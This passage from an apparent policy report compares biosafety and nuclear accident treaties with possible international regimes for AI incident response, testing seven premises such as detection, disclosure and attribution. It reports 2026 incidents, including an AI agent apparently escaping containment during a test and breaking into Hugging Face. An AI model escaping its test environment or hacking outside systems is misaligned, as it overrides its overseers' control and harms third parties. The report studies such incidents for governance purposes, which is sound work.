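Customer checks transfer to computing fairly well, but checks on the order itself do not. A DNA order contains the sequence the customer wants, but a provider asked for a thousand chips learns almost nothing about what they will run. Esvelt's objection also applies, because a customer can divide the work among several providers. The equivalent of the rule on benchtop machines would be a chip that runs only approved jobs, which would be far more intrusive because the same chips do a great deal of ordinary work.

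For accident response, keeping customer records may matter more than refusing orders. Suppose responders find a harmful program on a rented server and nobody knows whose agent put it there. A provider that had verified its customer could help identify the person responsible within hours, even if it had no reason to refuse the original order.

### Who has applied biology to AI

AI researchers followed the Asilomar example early. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at the same centre, which produced 23 principles for AI covering research, ethics and long-term risk. The principles did not specify what developers should report or to whom. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the leading developers did not stop. By then they had products and competitors, which the biologists of 1974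 mostly lacked.

Anthropic applied the idea of matching precautions to danger in its 2023 safety policy, which introduced "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. But a laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling, while a developer often learns what a new model can do only by testing it. Several of the 2026 escapes happened during such tests. NIH's draft sensibly bars work on new organisms, which pose a similar problem, until NIH has set the level of containment, but no agency does this for AI models.

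The three-phase incident regime in Ortega's *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* makes the most direct use of biology for accident reporting. It draws on two strengths of the American rules for laboratories: clear criteria for what to report, including spills that make nobody ill, and unannounced federal inspections of laboratories that hold certain dangerous agents.

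The inspections are a strong precedent, since nothing comparable exists for frontier AI. The reporting rules are a weaker precedent. Ortega says laboratories must notify NIH within 24 hours of an escape, but the cited section of the Guidelines is about particularly dangerous influenza viruses. The general deadline for significant accidents is 30 days. Ortega also leaves open-weight models for future research, although they are the part of AI that most resembles biology.

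### Where biology fits AI and where it does not

Biology is a better guide than nuclear power when many people can cause an accident. Regulators know where every commercial reactor is and who runs it, but they have no similar list of people who can modify microbes. In AI, a handful of companies train the most capable closed models, so a government could put reporting duties on each of them, as it does on nuclear operators. But anyone with suitable computers can run an open model, so responders may have no operator to contact.

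The biological comparison is also useful because viruses and some programs copy themselves. Unlike reactor fallout, which decays and thins out as it travels, they can do more damage in the tenth country they reach than in the first. An early warning is therefore valuable even when the first release looks trivial.

Biologists are also used to planning for misuse and accidents together. DNA screening is meant mainly to stop attackers, but its records could also help trace a careless laboratory. Doctors treat an outbreak before anyone knows how it began. The nuclear-accident regime offers less guidance on misuse because it grew out of a reactor failure. AI responders need to plan for both misuse and accidents, since they often cannot tell at first which one they are dealing with.

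The comparison is much weaker on speed. A person with influenza typically takes two or three days to infect someone else, while a program can copy itself to another server in seconds. The 72 hours that the health regulations allow for assessing and reporting an urgent event would often be too long for an AI incident. Some remedies for AI incidents are also faster, since a victim can change a password in a minute, whereas a new vaccine takes months.

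Biological incidents also leave outsiders better evidence than AI incidents do. A laboratory can sequence a virus from a patient sample and share the genome. After Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, laboratories abroad developed tests for it within days. Responders can identify a virus from its genome without help from whoever released it, although the genome does not always reveal where an outbreak began, and scientists still disagree about the origin of that coronavirus. After an AI incident, outsiders usually need the developer's records.

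Finally, existing public-health systems can detect a biological accident even if the laboratory responsible doesn't report it. Hospitals notice unusual illnesses, national laboratories identify them, and WHO can alert other countries. Computer emergency teams do some of this for cyberattacks, but they would probably not notice an AI agent that sends false tips to police forces in ten countries, because each force would see only one odd message.

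## Whether the nuclear analogy holds

The case for copying the nuclear-accident regime rests on seven premises:

1. Harm from AI incidents crosses borders.
2. Outsiders can detect an incident that its source conceals.
3. The possible sources are few and known.
4. States gain more from disclosing an incident than from hiding it.
5. Outside help can arrive in time to matter.
6. Responders can tell accidents apart from attacks.
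7. Governments can build the institution before a disaster.

If all seven conditions held, governments would have good reason to sign AI versions of the two 1986 nuclear conventions and give some body the job that the IAEA's emergency centre does. The nuclear regime has never fully met all seven either, so it is fairer to compare AI incident response with that regime's actual record.

### Objections aimed at weapons inspections

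Much of the published criticism of the analogy concerns proposals for an "IAEA for AI" rather than incident response. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Common objections to an "IAEA for AI" are that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that AI develops faster than institutions can respond, that private companies lead the field, that governments disagree about the risks, and that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules.

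Hatz replies that researchers often use the analogy in ways that don't need a close resemblance, for example to learn why an early plan for international control of atomic energy failed. That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but copying a treaty requires a closer resemblance. The review treats incident reporting separately, under domestic safety regulation, where researchers are fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear and aviation practice.

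In a 2023 Chatham House comment, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis reject the nuclear model because they think the IAEA's verification methods would not work for AI. They point out that nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can find tiny traces of these, whereas AI has no such materials. They may be right about inspections, but an accident-response body would not try to stop anyone from building a model and would have no hidden stocks to look for. The lack of physical traces would still matter to it, because outsiders may never notice an incident.

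The objection about enforcement, which Wasil also raises, barely applies to accident response, because the 1986 conventions have no penalties to enforce. The objections about speed, private companies and disagreement over risk do apply.

Supporters also sometimes blur the two jobs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the IAEA's work as combining rigorous inspections with technical assistance, and cites the accident conventions alongside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that wanted only a warning system could easily conclude that it had to accept inspectors too.

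### Harm across borders

Of the 2026 incidents with known victims, only the Medicare breach certainly crossed a border, and it did modest damage. The damage at Hugging Face was limited too. According to Scientific American, the company said it had found no evidence of changes to its public models or software.

People all over the world download models from Hugging Face. If the agents had altered a popular one, a break-in at one American company could have affected users in dozens of countries within days.

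Ordinary malicious software has already spread that fast. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House reports that WannaCry locked files at about a third of the trusts that run England's public health service and cost the service £92 million. The program did not use AI, but an AI agent that can break into servers could install a similar one on them.

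The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries, and suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It does not predict a severe loss of control.

The premise is therefore sound, though it rests more on what agents could do than on what they have done. Another difference is that forecasters can use the wind to list the countries at risk from fallout, whereas an agent's next target could be anywhere. A warning about an AI incident would have to go to every member at once, with more detail for any country whose systems appear in the developer's logs.

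### Detecting a concealed incident

Sweden detected fallout from Chernobyl with its own instruments before the Soviet government had disclosed the accident. AI incidents leave no fallout for other countries to detect, which is probably the most serious difference between the two technologies.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for substitutes among 24 tools that the IAEA uses to check for weapons programmes. The tools are used for inspections, but several don't depend on radiation and could also help detect accidents. The most promising is a database that automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. It tags each item by country and facility, and analysts then confirm or discard it. Krawec rates an equivalent for AI as highly feasible because researchers could build it without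 permission from any government or developer.

Other tools would need more cooperation. Krawec gives a medium rating to voluntary reports by developers, which could cover incidents and misuse, and a low rating to compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre, because these would require a central body with the power to demand them.

The OECD's existing monitor of AI incidents can record only what somebody has made public. Its entry on the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dates from 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Such a monitor is useful for counting incidents and finding patterns, but it could not have exposed the breach if both companies had kept quiet.

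Victims are a better independent source. An accident-response body that collected their reports could notice that dozens of organisations had seen the same odd behaviour in the same week, even if each thought its own case trivial. Records from cloud providers and warnings from developers' staff would also help. The IAEA gets much of its confidence from comparing governments' declarations with its inspectors' findings and public sources, and Krawec recommends overlapping sources for AI.

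Detecting an intrusion doesn't show whose agent was responsible. OpenAI publicly confirmed its role five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. By contrast, scientists could trace the 2017 ruthenium release to a region even though no one had acknowledged it.

For now this premise mostly fails. An AI regime would depend on developers' records much more than the nuclear regime depends on operators' records.

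### Few and known sources

Governments can easily find the few developers of the most capable closed models, but not every customer who runs an agent or everyone who uses an open-weight model. Researchers in Hatz's review point out that releasing a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

But the nuclear regime has also had to deal with unknown sources. Governments know where the power reactors are, but there are far more radioactive sources in hospitals, factories and abandoned equipment, and nobody is looking after some of them. Lost or misused sources account for most requests for assistance, including those from Brazil and Georgia. Georgia could get help because it had dangerous objects on its territory, regardless of who had left them there. Similarly, an AI body could help a hospital under attack from an AI agent before anyone knew who was running the agent.

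Reporting duties are harder to extend. A government cannot require a report from an operator it doesn't know about, and the operator may not realise that anything has gone wrong. A workable rule would probably put the duty on frontier developers and large cloud providers, and rely on victims to report other incidents. The rule would cover less and less of the danger if open models caught up with the best closed ones.

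### Whether states gain from disclosure

The United States and China both treat AI as a contest, which gives each a reason to hide its failures from the other. Chatham House's 2026 paper argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on companies it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. At the Security Council in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

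These objections are strong against binding limits and outside checks, but a warning that an agent has escaped involves neither. In the same week, according to Borenstein and Peltz, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The American government evidently thinks it can reject a global regulator and still discuss a way to exchange warnings. The Soviet Union and the United States also agreed to warn each other of nuclear accidents while they were still rivals.

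Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Hatz summarises research by Jeffrey Ding on American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing a full account of how an AI agent got past its developer's safeguards would require the same, for the same reason. A short warning reveals much less, which is another reason to separate the warning from the explanation, as the nuclear treaty does.

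Private ownership may make governments more willing to report AI accidents. The Soviet state ran Chernobyl, so admitting the accident meant admitting its own failure. A government that reports a private developer's accident has less to be embarrassed about, unless the AI agent was working for its armed forces or the developer is a company it wants to protect.

A state's incentive to disclose an incident also depends on how likely it is to be found out. Nuclear states have reported reliably when concealment was hopeless, but much less reliably when it was easy, as at Nyonoksa. AI incidents are easier to conceal, so the premise that states have an incentive to disclose is weaker for AI than for nuclear power. It is most likely to hold when the victim will find out anyway or the source country needs foreign help to stop the agent.

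### Help in time

Help that takes a day to organise can sometimes still be useful, even though a program can copy itself to a new server in seconds. WannaCry spread fast, but by the evening of the first day an independent security researcher had stopped its spread by buying a web address. The program was designed to check that address and shut down if it got an answer. The researcher had no official role and was partly lucky, since a program without that check would have kept spreading.

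Chatham House's account of the attack suggests that the victims lacked information. Some English health trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw in March, two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it. A prompt warning with instructions would have helped them more than a foreign team arriving the next day.

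Nuclear assistance seldom stops an accident either, and it often comes weeks after the accident began. AI responders could still help that late, when a victim needs to rebuild its records or check whether an intruder has left anything behind. Some AI incidents, such as the Medicare breach, have also left ample time for a warning.

Outside help could therefore often arrive in time to limit the damage or protect organisations an agent had not yet reached, but rarely in time to save the first victims of a fast-moving agent.

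### Accidents and attacks

An agent that escaped from a test looks to its victim much like an agent sent by a spy. According to the OECD's entry, the FBI became involved in the Hugging Face case. WannaCry looked like the work of ordinary criminals, and governments only later formally attributed it to a group linked to North Korea. Disputes over who caused an incident can ruin cooperation. Chatham House names the contested origin of COVID-19 as one reason the pandemic did so little to improve international crisis arrangements.

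A government could also pass off an attack as an accident. It could send an agent into foreign networks and, if caught, claim that the agent had escaped from a test. A warning system that accepted such claims without question would give attackers a ready excuse. But by making this claim, the government would also admit that the agent came from its territory. Other countries could then ask it to shut the agent down and share the logs, and would have good reason to be suspicious if it refused.

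Responders can do most of their work without settling the question, since a stolen password needs replacing whoever took it.

An early warning can also prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia and other countries, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They suspected a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. AI warnings would likewise have to reach the military and intelligence staff who watch for attacks, as well as the civilian office named as the point of contact.

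Some critics think that the choice between accident and attack leaves out negligence. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model pursued goals its developer had not intended. They blame poor corporate oversight and want more attention to liability. The two sides differ partly in emphasis, because the panel also said that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But the critics have a point, because the word "accident" can make a careless decision sound like bad luck. A response body could avoid this problem by leaving investigators and courts to decide who was at fault.

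This premise is false in the early stages of many incidents, but accident response depends on it less than on any of the others.

### Before or after a disaster

The nuclear precedent only partly supports building the institution first. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, nearly thirty years before the Chernobyl disaster, but they did so to promote civilian nuclear power and keep it from military use. They agreed to the treaty duties to warn and assist only after the disaster.

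Other cases show how much the result depends on what already exists:

| Event | What already existed | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The IAEA | Voluntary safety reviews, but no treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A UN environment programme and substitutes under development | A treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible, in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The IAEA, with the Soviet Union as a member | Two conventions within five months |
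| SARS, 2003 | WHO and its older health regulations | Stronger regulations in 2005 |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | The Financial Stability Board and stricter rules on bank capital |
| Fukushima, 2011 | The IAEA and the 1986 conventions | A non-binding action plan |
| WannaCry, 2017 | National cyber agencies | Stronger national agencies, but little international change |
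| COVID-19, from 2019 | WHO, without powers of enforcement | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States |

Five conditions seem to make an agreement more likely: a trusted institution, a clear cause, harm in several countries, governments with shared interests, and a ready solution. Three Mile Island harmed nobody abroad, so other governments studied it and changed their own rules. Chemical companies resisted limits on ozone-destroying gases for about a decade, until the largest American producer had profitable substitutes and came to support a treaty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments disagreed about the cause and competed for vaccines.

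Chernobyl met all five conditions. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, but might well have stayed away from a conference called by Western governments. The OECD had nuclear specialists but no Soviet member, and the UN's disaster relief office had neither the technical knowledge nor experience of drafting such treaties. Setting up a new organisation would probably have taken years.

These are a few famous cases, and the conditions overlap, so they are a rough guide at best. AI falls short on most of the conditions. No body has both technical expertise and the trust of the US and Chinese governments, the cause of an incident can be hard to establish, and many of the remedies depend on private companies. Wasil adds that the IAEA's founding required broad agreement about the danger, which the atomic bombs of 1945 had made plain. Governments have no such agreement about the danger of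 AI.

So far the Hugging Face breach resembles Three Mile Island more than Chernobyl. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists the early responses as questions from Congress, an industry pledge, disclosures by two other developers and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence". Nearly all of this happened inside the United States, although the UN later discussed the breach.

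Chatham House argues in its 2026 paper that a crisis may make a binding agreement possible. It considers one nearly impossible now, because the leading powers want an advantage and the companies have more money and expertise than their regulators. A crisis could briefly change that by making the danger of doing nothing obvious and weakening the usual vetoes. It would be most likely to lead to an agreement if it had a clear cause and hurt all the major powers about equally, as the 2008 financial crisis did. Chatham House calls this approach "explicitly second-best" and warns that countries left out of the negotiations may have the results imposed on them, as poorer countries did after the 2008 crisis.

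The main risk of waiting is that the crisis may have a disputed cause, like COVID-19, and leave governments less willing to cooperate than before. It could also do irreparable harm. The UN's experts warned in July that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Governments have sometimes agreed on rules before any disaster, as they did for Antarctica in 1959 and outer space in 1967, though private companies had much less money at stake in either place than they do in AI. An institution can also start small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and became extensive later. Zhang and colleagues find that the European Union, the United States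 and China are independently developing similar tools for AI emergencies, including rapid incident reports. Officials who already have these tools at home should find it easier to connect them.

The two positions overlap, since Chatham House also wants draft treaties, contacts and exercises ready before a crisis. They differ over whether governments will accept binding duties beforehand. Kratsios's statement makes it unlikely that governments will accept such duties under a new global body that includes the United States. Britain wants a single set of global safety standards and plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, but these are still only intentions. Contact points, draft terms for assistance and joint exercises are much easier to arrange, and would be useful even if no treaty followed.

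### What survives if a premise fails

The nuclear regime has several functions, which depend on different premises. An affected country can ask for help even if the source of the incident denies everything. Developers can learn from incidents that never crossed a border, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. Notification is the most vulnerable function because it relies on the country with the most to hide. The numbers in the table refer to the premises listed at the start of the section.

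| Function | Premises it needs | Premises it can survive without | What remains if a needed premise fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 1 and 4; 2 and 3 make it much more reliable | 5, because recipients can protect themselves; 6, because a warning can leave the cause open | Without 4, warnings from victims and from developers under a legal duty |
| Grading | Either 2 or 4, because somebody must supply the facts | 1, 3, 5 and 6 | Provisional grades based on what victims can see |
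| Assistance | 5 | 1, 2, 3 and 4; usually 6, though helpers may hesitate during an attack | Without 5, help with recovery and advice for organisations not yet hit |
| Learning | 4, or laws that compel disclosure; 3 makes it easier to reach those who can fix the fault | 1, 5 and 6; partly 2, since developers can study incidents that only they know about | Lessons from the incidents that developers choose to publish |
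| All four, as a permanent international service | 7 | None of the functions needs a new organisation to begin | National contact points, existing emergency teams and draft agreements |
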